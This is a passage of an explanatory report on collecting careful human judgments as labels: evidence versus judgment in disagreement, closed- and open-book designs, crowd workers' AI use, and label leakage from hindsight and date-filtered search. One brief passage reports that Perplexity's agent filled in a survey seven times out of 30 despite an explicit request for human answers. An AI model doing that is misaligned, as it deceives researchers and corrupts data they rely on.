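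*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, with a neater design. Half the participants discussed sharing tax revenue between towns first and expanding an airport second, and the other half discussed them in the opposite order. Halfway through, everyone had received the same invitation, briefing material and chance to chat informally, but each half had formally discussed only one issue.

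Most of the change on revenue sharing came from the formal discussions, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*. The effect on the airport question was smaller, probably because it was already a prominent local issue and people had heard most of the arguments.

The airport result fits the idea that discussion works partly by giving people facts. If discussion only made people reason more carefully, it might also change their views on a familiar issue, although they may already have done that reasoning. In a group of fifteen, someone may know how a neighbouring town spends its money or what happened the last time the council tried something similar. Hearing this gives the other members outside evidence, which is also unavailable to a predictor that sees only the questionnaire and the briefing.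 To work out how much the group gained from thinking, a researcher would need a record of what its members told one another.

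## Why do careful researchers of the same question disagree?

Suppose four people research Romney's claim that he cut state spending, and each has time to find only one document. Alice and Ben find a table of the state's raw spending totals, which rose by 24%. Carla and Dev find a report that adjusts the totals for inflation and shows that they fell by 0.3%.

| Researcher | Document | Chance that the claim is true |
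|---|---|---|
| Alice | Raw totals | 0% |
| Ben | Raw totals | 20% |
| Carla | Inflation-adjusted totals | 50% |
| Dev | Inflation-adjusted totals | 90% |

Most of the disagreement, but not all of it, comes from researchers reading different documents. Carla and Dev read the same report and still disagree, apparently because Carla doubts that a fall of 0.3% counts as a cut.

### Splitting the disagreement

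Let E, standing alone, be the evidence that a person happened to find. (E followed by a bracket still means an average.) The variance of slow judgments on one input then splits into two parts:

Var(S|X) = Var(E[S|X, E] | X) + E[Var(S|X, E) | X]

The term before the plus sign is the *evidence part*. It measures how much the average verdict of people who found the same set of evidence changes from one set to another. The term after the plus sign is the *judgment part*, the variance that remains among people who have the same evidence.

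Suppose each of the four researchers stands for a quarter of the people who might have done the job. The average verdict is 0.1 among people with the raw totals, 0.7 among people with the adjusted ones, and 0.4 overall. Each group's average is 0.3 from the overall average, so the evidence part of the variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The judgment part is the average of the variances within the two groups, 0.01 for the raw totals and 0.04 for the adjusted ones, which is 0.025. The total variance is therefore 0.115, and the evidence part is 78% of it.

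A predictor with only the claim can do no better than forecast 0.4, with an average squared error of 0.115. If it also has the document the researcher found, it can forecast 0.1 or 0.7 instead, and its error falls to 0.025. Reducing the error further would require information about the researcher, such as how strictly Carla uses the word "cut".

The split between evidence and judgment also depends on how widely people search. If all four had found both documents, none of their disagreement would have come from differences in evidence. But they would still have had to choose between raw and adjusted dollars, as Jacobson did, so some of the disagreement would probably have counted as judgment instead.

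### Measuring the two parts

Researchers can measure the judgment part of the variance by giving one person's evidence to somebody else, asking for an independent verdict, and comparing the two verdicts. Half the average squared difference between such verdicts equals the judgment part, and the same calculation for people who searched separately gives the whole variance. Subtracting the judgment part from the whole variance leaves the evidence part.

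Resnick and colleagues similarly had workers judge articles from links that other workers had found. People who share evidence mustn't discuss it, unlike the judges in *TASTE*, who did so before revising their scores, because discussion can change the information gap and the reasoning gap at once.

The method has a weakness even without discussion. People usually pass on only part of what they read, and someone who has already decided that a claim is false may pass on just the evidence against it. The recipient will then tend to agree, and the tester will attribute that agreement to the evidence rather than to the sender's judgment in selecting it.

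Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) came close to this method in *AVeriTeC* when they built a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. For each claim, one annotator (the "searcher") read the fact-checking article, wrote questions about the claim and answered them from web pages. The searcher then chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence, which also covers true claims that leave out important context. Another annotator (the "checker") chose a verdict from only the claim, questions and answers, without seeing the article.

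If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps. If the new verdicts also differed, the team discarded the claim. About 27% of the claims in the finished dataset needed this second round, and the share would be higher with the discarded claims included.

Some of the disagreements in that 27% came from evidence the checker didn't have, so the figure doesn't measure differences in judgment alone. The searcher had read a professional's article and might have relied on a detail that never made it into the answers. Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed the check to catch this problem.

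The team also had new annotators redo the search for 100 claims. The verdicts matched on about 71% of them, which is 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A stricter version of the measure, which accounts for most claims in the dataset being false, gives 0.503.

People who searched separately disagreed on about 29% of claims, hardly more than the 27% for people who shared written evidence. This small gap is weak evidence that searching separately makes little difference, because the separate searchers worked from the same fact-checking article, which would have pulled their verdicts together, and the 100 claims came from a dataset that already excluded the most disputed cases.

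The separate searchers often found different evidence for the same verdict. For a claim about drinking in South Africa, one found that the country ranked ninth of 53 African countries for alcohol consumption, and another found that average consumption was 7.1 litres per person. Such differences don't count toward the evidence part, which includes only differences that change the verdict.

Discarding disputed claims makes sense for a benchmark that needs one right answer per claim, but it may make a predictor of slow judgments too confident, because the training data then omits the questions on which careful people disagree most.

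### One dataset, twenty-nine answers

Giving researchers the same data removes most of the disagreement that comes from having different evidence. In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of analysts the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones.

The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means that the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. The answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and nine did not. If we score those twenty as 1 and the rest as 0, the variance is 0.21, not far below the maximum possible 0.25. (This exaggerates the disagreement a little, since two teams with nearly the same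 estimate can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.)

Careless work doesn't seem to explain the differences, since peer ratings of the analyses' quality didn't account for them. Silberzahn and colleagues conclude that even honest experts may find such variation hard to avoid.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from reading the question differently. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) cites Kummerfeld and Jones's distinction between an overarching question and the formal questions into which analysts translate it. Romney's claim raises one overarching question, but analysts can translate it into a formal question about raw dollars or one about inflation-adjusted dollars, and the two have different answers.

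AI analysts disagree too. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave many AI analysts the same dataset and hypothesis, varying the language model and the wording of the instructions. The datasets it used included the one about referees. The analysts chose different statistical methods and controlled for different numbers of variables. Blunders don't fully explain the disagreement, which remained after a separate AI auditor removed analyses with clear mistakes.

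Some choices that change a result are less reasonable than others, though. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI analysts looked for alternative choices that would affect the findings of published papers. In 41 of the 55 affected findings, only one analyst identified the problem, which suggests that a single analyst misses most of them. But a medical expert then examined ten of the cases scored as most serious, and in nine found no defensible alternative that changed the finding in an important way.

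The judgment part therefore mixes reasonable differences of opinion with mistakes that more thought would correct. Estimating the causes of this part also takes many analysts. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) calculated how much of the variation between teams in an earlier immigration study could be explained by their recorded choices. When it used only 20 of the 73 teams, the estimate was unstable and rose to about 81%.

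### One question, different studies

Professional researchers gather their own evidence when they write a systematic review. They follow a stated procedure to find and select the studies on a question, then summarise them, so two reviews of the same question ought to include much the same studies.

Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, compared ten systematic reviews on whether eating less salt prevents heart disease, strokes and deaths. Together, the reviews included 48 studies. If one review included a study, the chance that another did too was only 27%, or 15% for randomised trials. Four reviews concluded that cutting salt helps, three concluded the opposite, and three were inconclusive.

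Reviews of salt reduction tended to include more of the studies that agreed with their conclusions. Reviews in favour of cutting salt included 43.7% of the studies in favour, compared with 23.0% for the other reviews. Reviews against it included 41.5% of the studies against, compared with 14.4% for the others.

Whether this is a large evidence part depends on what E means, because reviewers don't include everything they find. A reviewer who thinks that only randomised trials count will leave out any other kind of study they find. The formula treats that decision as a difference in evidence if E means the studies reviewers *included*, and as a difference in judgment if E means the studies they *came across*. Trinquart and colleagues think the disagreement goes beyond differences in selection criteria and reflects uncertainty about what should count as evidence.

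Neal (2016), replying to them, attributed more of the disagreement to judgment. He argued that a balanced assessment of the evidence favours cutting salt, and questioned "the reasoning skills of the non-believers". Neal chairs the Australian division of a group that campaigns against salt, so he is not a neutral judge of the other side's reasoning.

Reviews can also include very different studies and still agree. Woodman, Thomas and Dickson (2012), in *How explicable are differences between reviews that appear to address a similar research question?*, examined eight reviews of community programmes to promote exercise. Of the 28 studies, 22 appeared in only one review, yet the conclusions were similar. Most omissions had a simple explanation, such as a review that covered only sports organisations. *Overlapping meta-analyses on the same topic* describes eleven analyses of whether statins prevent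 an irregular heartbeat after heart surgery. They differed in which studies they included, but their results were always similar or identical.

When the available studies mostly agree, it hardly matters which ones a reviewer finds, so the overlap between two people's sources is a poor measure of how much of their disagreement comes from having different evidence.

Jadad and colleagues devised a routine that medical researchers use when reviews conflict. The researchers check whether the reviews address the same question and, if so, whether they include the same studies. If the studies are the same, they next look at how the reviewers extracted and combined the results, as *Effectiveness of stop smoking interventions among adults* explains. If the studies differ, they compare the selection criteria and then the searches. Anyone collecting slow judgments could use the same routine if the people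 making the judgments save their sources.

### Bias, information and noise

If the true answers become known, researchers can also ask which differences between people made their judgments better. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues developed the BIN model to do this for forecasts in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021).

They explain information, bias and noise with a game in which forecasters estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. Someone who knows neither result should say 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts vary with the outcome, so the variation is *information*. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% instead of 25%, which is *bias*. A forecaster who hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for one of the two will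 also switch between 50% and 0%, but this variation is unrelated to the outcome, so it is *noise*.

For real events, the model assumes that an event happens if a hidden quantity Z\* is above zero, and that each forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, Z. Then

- bias = E[Z] − E[Z\*]
- information = Cov(Z, Z\*)
- noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

where Cov, the covariance, measures how closely the two quantities move together. The model also assumes that both are normally distributed and that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise.

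Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned some people to a tutorial on probability, and some to teams whose members could debate one another's forecasts. The table covers forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better. The last three columns show each component's contribution as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

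| Change | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training individuals | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |

(The percentages come from the fitted model, so they don't add up exactly to the change in the actual scores.)

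Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to reduce biases. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it helped people turn vague hunches into consistent numbers. The mismatch is also partly a matter of definition, because the tutorial warned against overconfidence, which most psychologists would call a bias but the BIN model counts as noise.

Teams reduced noise most, then bias, and also added some information. The model doesn't separate information gaps from reasoning gaps, because the added information could have come either from facts that members shared or from better use of facts they already had. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all noise would cut the comparison groups' error by about half, but they acknowledge that the noise term might also include systematic effects that the model leaves out.

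Noise in the BIN model differs from the judgment part. If two forecasters read different but accurate news reports, their disagreement belongs to the evidence part, and the model counts much of it as information. If one believes a false report, the resulting error also belongs to the evidence part, but the model may count it as noise.

### What averaging leaves behind

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used the BIN model to compare ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduced bias and drew more information from the forecasters.

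In the Romney example, the average verdict of sixteen independent researchers would have a variance of 0.115/16, or about 0.007, so it would nearly always be close to 0.4. But averaging doesn't give anyone the document they missed, and people who had read both documents wouldn't say 0.4. Jacobson had both sets of figures and rated the claim False.

Averaging also can't correct an error that everyone shares. If both documents had copied the same wrong total from a state report, a thousand researchers would repeat the mistake, and their average would look very precise. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) raises a similar problem with studies like the one on referees. All the estimates come from one dataset, so they aren't independent, and averaging the 29 teams' answers would not remove a quirk in the data.

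Agreement among researchers can also hide a predictor's information gap, as in the governors example, where everyone who checks finds the same budget. Collecting several labels for each question shows how much luck affected the search, but not how much information the predictor is missing.

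## Should slow judgments be collected with outside research allowed or forbidden?

Evans and colleagues collected slow judgments both with and without outside research. For estimation questions, volunteers couldn't look anything up. They gave an answer within 15 seconds, could change it over the next 60, and then had another 180 for the slow answer. For political claims, the three stages lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and the page included a search tool. If someone's answer about a political claim changed between stages, we can't tell from the answers alone whether it changed because of something they read or because they thought about it longer.

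A closed-book label depends on the input and what the person already knows, so a predictor with similar background knowledge has a fair chance of forecasting it. But the label may be wrong if the answer depends on a fact the person couldn't look up. An open-book label is usually better informed, although some of Aslett's participants came to believe false articles after searching. But it also depends on which pages the person found, which a predictor can't infer from the claim. Saving the pages with the label solves much of this problem, but it costs money.

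### Five ways to collect the labels

| Design | What it measures | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book with a time limit | What people can work out from the input and memory | Minutes per label | Wrong answers, secret look-ups |
| Closed-book with a fixed dossier | What people conclude from a given set of documents | Reading time, plus the work of compiling each dossier | The compiler's choices may settle the answer |
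| Open-book without records | What people conclude after their own research | Minutes to hours per label | Nobody can later tell which facts mattered |
| Open-book with searches and pages saved | The same, along with the evidence | Research time, plus software and storage | People may search differently when watched |
| Closed-book, then open-book | Both answers and the change between them | The sum of both | The first answer may influence the second |

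Much existing data resembles judgments collected with outside research allowed but not recorded. For example, Evans and colleagues point out that a reviewer's score for an academic paper doesn't show whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on it or two hours. They suggest that future projects record people's use of web search.

A dossier makes labels easier to predict, because the predictor can read the same documents. But whoever compiles it can strongly influence the verdicts. For example, including only the raw totals or only the inflation-adjusted ones could decide most verdicts on Romney's claim.

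The two-stage design shows where research matters. For example, research might move Alice's probability for Romney's claim from 25% closed-book to 0%. A large change identifies a claim on which a model without the facts is likely to do badly, though it doesn't measure the predictor's information gap, which also depends on what the model has stored.

### The jury as a closed-book institution

Courts have long used the dossier design. Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.15 Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction for federal trials in the western United States, jurors must decide on the evidence they receive in court and may not consult dictionaries, search the internet or visit places that come up in the case.

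The ban on outside research by jurors protects each side's right to a verdict based on evidence tested at trial. Witnesses swear to tell the truth, and the opposing lawyers can question them. A web page that a juror reads at home is not tested this way, and the side it harms has no chance to respond. The Judicial Conference's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2020) trace the rule to the Sixth Amendment of the US Constitution, which guarantees an impartial jury.

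The drawback of this protection is that jurors may never hear a true and relevant fact because neither side presented it or the judge excluded it. The benefit is that the court record contains nearly everything a juror may properly use, apart from general knowledge and impressions of the witnesses. Two opposing sides also choose the evidence, which is a safeguard that a labelling project normally lacks. A project could copy this by asking one person to collect documents that support a claim and another to collect documents against it.

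Some jurors research their cases online despite the rule against it. *Juror and Jury Use of New Media*, by Hannaford-Agor, Rottman and Waters, describes a 2008 British survey of 668 former jurors, in which 5% of those in ordinary trials and 12% of those in high-profile trials said they had looked online for coverage of their case. The true figures may well have been higher, because respondents were admitting to misconduct, and the rate may have risen since, because few jurors carried smartphones in 2008. In a Florida drug trial, a judge who discovered that one juror had researched the case online questioned the other eleven, and eight admitted to doing the same.

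Some people also misunderstand a ban on outside research. In a small American pilot study by Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, only about two-thirds of prospective jurors recognised that researching the case online would violate the judge's instructions. A labelling project should therefore specify whether people may use a dictionary or a calculator, or ask a friend.

Judges rarely catch jurors who break the rules. *Jurors’ and Attorneys’ Use of Social Media* (Dunn, 2014) surveyed 494 federal judges and found that only 7% had detected jurors using social media during a trial in the previous two years. About two-thirds of those who rated their preventive measures called them "very successful", but 89% of the 228 judges who explained their ratings said they had no way of knowing whether jurors had complied. The survey was mainly about social media, not research, but secret research is surely no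 easier to detect. Judges who did find out most often heard it from another juror, and a worker who labels claims alone at home has nobody nearby who could report them.

Courts can also enforce a ban on outside research by threatening jurors with prosecution, while a labelling project can refuse to pay people who break the ban. The Law Commission's *Contempt of court* notes that a 2015 law made prohibited research by jurors a criminal offence in England and Wales.

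### Stopping paid workers from looking things up

In a pilot study on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, Evans and colleagues struggled to find a payment scheme that would make workers try hard without looking up the answers. A bonus for accuracy encourages workers to search, but with a flat fee they can earn just as much by quickly entering 50% for every question. For the main study, they recruited volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

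Researchers who test political knowledge in online surveys have the same problem, and simple measures have had some success. Munzert, Guess and Yang tracked the web browsing of people in a German and an American survey panel. In the German panel, between 0 and 12% of people looked up the answer, depending on the question, and 23% did so at least once. In the American panel, where people had pledged not to cheat, fewer than 1% did. The panels differed in other ways, so the pledge may not explain the whole difference.

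*Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys* gives more direct evidence. Firm instructions reduced look-ups by about two-thirds. Also having people promise not to look things up, and asking those who did to stop, halved the remaining rate to 3%. Replacing written questions about who holds an office with photographs eliminated look-ups, presumably because it is harder to search for a face. But these were quick questions that people either could or couldn't answer from memory. People who spend five minutes alone with a difficult claim have more time and more reason to search.

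### Chatbots in closed-book labels

A worker who asks a chatbot gets both outside facts and the chatbot's reasoning, so the label no longer shows what a person could work out alone. If the predictor is also a language model, such labels may be unusually easy for it to predict, which would lead its developers to overestimate how well it predicts people's own judgments.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their work on Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants. These workers used ChatGPT for 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. About 68% of them had used it for at least one submission, but 5% of them produced 64% of the assisted submissions.

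About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning. About half involved restricted answers, such as ratings or choices, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 cases where the instructions prohibited AI and the study's researchers had already accepted or rejected the work. The researchers had accepted and paid for the work in all 60.

For slow judgments, 1% is probably too low an estimate. Workers got help more often on longer and better-paid tasks, and slow judgments are both (although consulting a chatbot may itself make a task longer). About three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues didn't collect. But they studied only people who used ChatGPT every week, which would push the estimate up.

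The platform seems to matter far more than any of this. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on two platforms in 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk of using AI, based on copying, pasting and participants' own admissions. Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm their suspicions.

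They also tried two remedies:

- **Asking people not to use AI.** On Prolific, the number of suspected users fell from four in 50 to none in 50. The groups were too small for this to be statistically significant.
- **Blocking copy and paste.** On MTurk, 29.4% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence. Another sign of trouble was that 13.7% of responses had no keystroke data, which suggests that some people had disabled the block.

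The Judicial Conference's instructions include a question judges can ask jurors each morning about whether they have come across outside information. A similar question would have identified no one using AI in Xu and Malkin's study on Prolific, because every participant denied it, including those Xu and Malkin suspected. Asking still takes almost no effort. An explicit request for human answers also stops some AI agents that fill in surveys by themselves. When Xu and Malkin tested agents on the survey with such a request, Claude refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's agent completed the survey seven times out of 30.

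Warnings alone aren't enough to prevent AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers had noticed AI use. Most of the 44 had taken precautions, usually including a warning. Researchers who had noticed AI use may have been keener to respond to the survey. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest laboratory or supervised sessions when human answers are essential. One respondent prefers a small in-house group and random checks.

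### A plan for 1,000 claims

Suppose a team wants slow judgments on 1,000 political claims. The judges and the predictor all receive the exact quotation, the sentences around it, the speaker and the date. The search tool blocks fact-checkers' articles, because otherwise the quickest way to research a claim would be to copy the verdict.

| Group | Claims | People per claim | What each person does | Total hours |
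|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1,000 | 3 | Answers after 30 seconds, again after 4.5 more minutes closed-book, and again after 20 minutes of research | 1,250 |
| Extra thinking | 200 | 3 | Gives the same two early answers, then thinks for 20 more minutes closed-book | 250 |
| Research only | 200 | 3 | Researches for 25 minutes and answers once | 250 |
| Dossier | 1,000 | 2 | Reads the pages that one main-group member opened and answers within 10 minutes | 333 |

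The total is about 2,080 hours, or roughly $42,000 at $20 an hour, before platform fees and software. The extra-thinking and research-only groups work on the same 200 claims, which the team picks at random. A person can judge many claims but takes only one role on each.

The extra-thinking group is included because research also gives people more time to think. If the main group's answers move by 30 points on average during the research stage and the extra-thinking group's answers move by 10, research probably accounts for about 20 points. The research-only group shows whether giving early answers changes the final one, as it did for some of Bago's participants.

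The two dossier readers see every page the searcher opened, including those that didn't support the searcher's conclusion, but none of the searcher's notes or answers. The team can then estimate the judgment part of the variance from the differences between the two readers' answers. The team can also give a predictor the same pages and test it against the readers' answers.

In the main group, the software locks the closed-book answer before the search tool appears. People have less reason to cheat because they will be allowed to search within five minutes. They may be tempted to sit idle until then, so the team asks for a sentence of reasoning with the closed-book answer and pays the accuracy bonus only for the final answer.

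A small group of workers probably causes most of the trouble, so it makes sense to vet workers as well as their answers. The team takes a pledge from each worker and occasionally asks a closed-book question about a fact almost no one would know. Someone who keeps getting these right is probably looking them up. Where workers are recruited also matters. The main group gives 3,000 closed-book answers after five minutes, and about 30 of them would involve a chatbot at the rate of chatbot use reported by Sehgal and colleagues. Xu and Malkin's rates would put the number at 240 for Prolific and 2,500 for MTurk.

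With each label, the team stores:

- the exact input and instructions
- every answer, with the time the person actually took
- whether the person had already seen the claim or a fact-check of it
- every search, the results it returned, and a dated copy of each page opened
- the passages that the person says decided the answer
- any chatbot conversation during the research stage, with the model's name and version

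The copies matter because a saved address may later lead to different text or a missing page. The software should record only what happens in its own search window, so that it doesn't collect people's private browsing. If the team suspects that someone broke the rules, it marks the label and runs the analysis with and without that label. Unlike *AVeriTeC*, the team also keeps claims on which people disagree.

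A team with a fifth of the budget could keep just one main-group person per claim, which takes about 417 hours. It would lose its measure of disagreement and its checks on extra thinking and early answers, but it would still have a closed-book answer, an open-book answer and the evidence behind the change between them. It could pay for dossier readers later if it had saved the pages.

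## Can a label depend on facts that did not exist when the question was written?

In the plan for 1,000 claims, the team saves a dated copy of every page that people open. The dates matter because someone who researches a claim months after a politician made it can find facts that nobody had at the time. A predictor that must answer on the day of the claim can't find those facts, however good its search tool is.

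### Three kinds of missing fact

On 11 November 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) before 2024. The question's wording leaves out at least three kinds of fact.

| Kind of fact | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that existed but was not in the input | North Korea tested an ICBM | 29 November 2017 |
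| Evidence created later | State media reported that the leadership was considering a return to suspended tests | 20 January 2022 |
| The outcome | North Korea launched another ICBM | 24 March 2022 |

The 2017 test is ordinary outside evidence. If a predictor lacked it, its developers could have added a document about it on the day the question opened. The state media report and the 2022 launch came later, so developers could not have added them that day.

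The date of the slow judgments therefore changes what a predictor has to predict. Suppose the evidence available on the opening day justified a 70% chance of a launch, and everyone who researched the question carefully that day answered 0.7. A predictor could in principle match them exactly. People who researched it in 2024 would answer 1 if there had been a launch and 0 if there hadn't. Over many such questions, their answers would have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no predictor using only what people knew on the opening day could expect a mean squared error below that.

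A label can depend on later facts if the goal is to predict them. A forecasting test, for example, uses the outcome as its label because it measures whether forecasts come true. But a project to predict what a careful person would have concluded in November 2021 needs judgments made in November 2021. Label leakage occurs when a label or a model's input contains information that would not be available when the prediction is needed. Answers given in 2024 would leak the outcome into that project's labels. A web page from 2022 in the model's input would be a leak in either case.

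### Judges who already know what happened

A team short of fresh questions might ask people to judge an old one as if they didn't know how it turned out, but people seem to be bad at this.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003) describes an experiment in which students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between British troops and Gurkha raiders from Nepal. One group of 20 students read only the description. Each of four other groups of 20 read the same text plus a final sentence that reported a different one of four possible outcomes as true, so three of these groups were told something false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

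| Outcome of the war | Estimate with no outcome reported | Estimate when told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

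Some increase may be reasonable, because news that the Gurkhas won is slight evidence that they were stronger than the description suggests. Fischhoff accepts that people could legitimately learn from an outcome in this way. But the increase hardly shrank when he told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome (9.2 points). It was similar (8.7 points) when students had to guess the answers of other students who hadn't known the outcome, a task close to a predictor's job.

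The reported outcome also changed which facts students thought were important. Students told of a British victory gave extra weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after defeats. If people in a labelling project reported which passages decided their answer, their reports would contain this distortion too.

The evidence from repeat experiments is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), had 890 participants and found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The report of the other failure, from 2024, gives its result in almost the same words,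 so it may come from the same data. These results make it hard to guess the size of the effect in a new group of people.

Outcomes also affect how experts judge other people's work. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the original and altered cases at random into two sets and didn't tell the reviewers the purpose of the study.

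Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. The opposite change raised it by 28 points. Caplan and colleagues found a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs. A worse injury might be evidence of a mistake that the case notes omit, but this seems a weak justification for a change of about 30 points when the described care is the same.

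*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports a more recent experiment with a similar result. Sixty-two supervisors marked the diagnostic decisions of trainee family doctors out of ten. The average mark was 6.26 when the last sentence of the case reported a good outcome and 5.25 when it reported a bad one. Marks of five or less counted as insufficient, so the last sentence could easily determine whether a trainee passed.

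More research doesn't necessarily reduce hindsight bias. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* suggests that the bias could be worse with real case files than with its short descriptions, because a doctor who knows that a patient did badly can search a long file for warning signs. Someone who researches an old political claim for 20 minutes can search in the same way.

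### Fact-checks that arrive before the claim

Tests of AI models have the same fault when the models receive evidence that is newer than the question. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) calls evidence "unleaked" if it contains only information that existed before someone verified the claim.

One example is the claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Before fact-checkers looked into it, there was probably no document stating that making the vaccine would not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to write one. The fact-checkers traced the claim to a false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil found in sharks. The article they published is excellent evidence against the claim, but a model facing a new claim wouldn't have an article like it.

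Fact-checkers often refute a false claim without evidence that directly contradicts it. Among 75 false claims that a text-based system could in principle handle, they used such evidence for only 20. For 49 others, they had to find out what the claim was based on and show that the source was unreliable or didn't support it.

Glockner and colleagues then searched for leaks in MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs claims with snippets from Google results. Their automatic search found leaked evidence for about 70% of some 16,000 false or misleading claims. One snippet attached to a story about a woman on a desert island read "The Truth: The story is a hoax". The researchers also hand-checked 100 claims for which the automatic search had found nothing, and 32 had leaks. Allowing for the search's few false alarms, the true share is probably about 77%.

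The leaks made a large difference to BERT, a small language model trained on the dataset. It chose the right label for 59.3% of PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence, compared with 25.9% of those where the search had found no leak. Overall, it did almost as well without seeing the claim (51.3%) as with it (51.9%). It could often get the verdict from the snippets alone, as DeVerna and colleagues' models could from summaries that ended with PolitiFact's ruling. Newer, stronger models would surely be at least as good at copying a verdict.

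Later evidence can also make a correct label look wrong. Among the 100 claims that they checked by hand, Glockner and colleagues found five that had been false when somebody made them but became true afterwards. A careful person who searched for those claims today could easily call them true. (When Aslett and colleagues repeated their search experiment months after publication, they also gave later evidence time to appear, in that case deliberately.)

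### Searching the past with today's search engine

Researchers often test forecasting models on questions that have already resolved, because waiting for outcomes takes months or years. To recreate the past, they limit web searches to pages from before a certain date, but this doesn't work well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, limited to January to September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

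El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how common such leaks are. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, set the date limit to the day each question opened, and retrieved about 100 pages per question. A language model scored the pages for leaks, and its scores exactly matched human scores on 76% of a sample.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
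|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one page that gave a strong hint or more | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

An example about North Korea shows how later information can leak into search results. Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches up to 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with nothing new in the main text, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned an ICBM launch in December 2023. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, a timeline of the conflict gave away the answer because it ran to 2025 and didn't mention a war.

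El Lahib and colleagues gave a model different sets of these pages for 93 yes-or-no questions. Its average squared error was 0.242 when the pages contained no later information, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. The error fell to 0.108 when the pages contained strong hints or the answer. The researchers chose questions with at least one revealing page, so the improvement in an ordinary test would be smaller. But someone who saw only the better score might well conclude that the model was good at forecasting.

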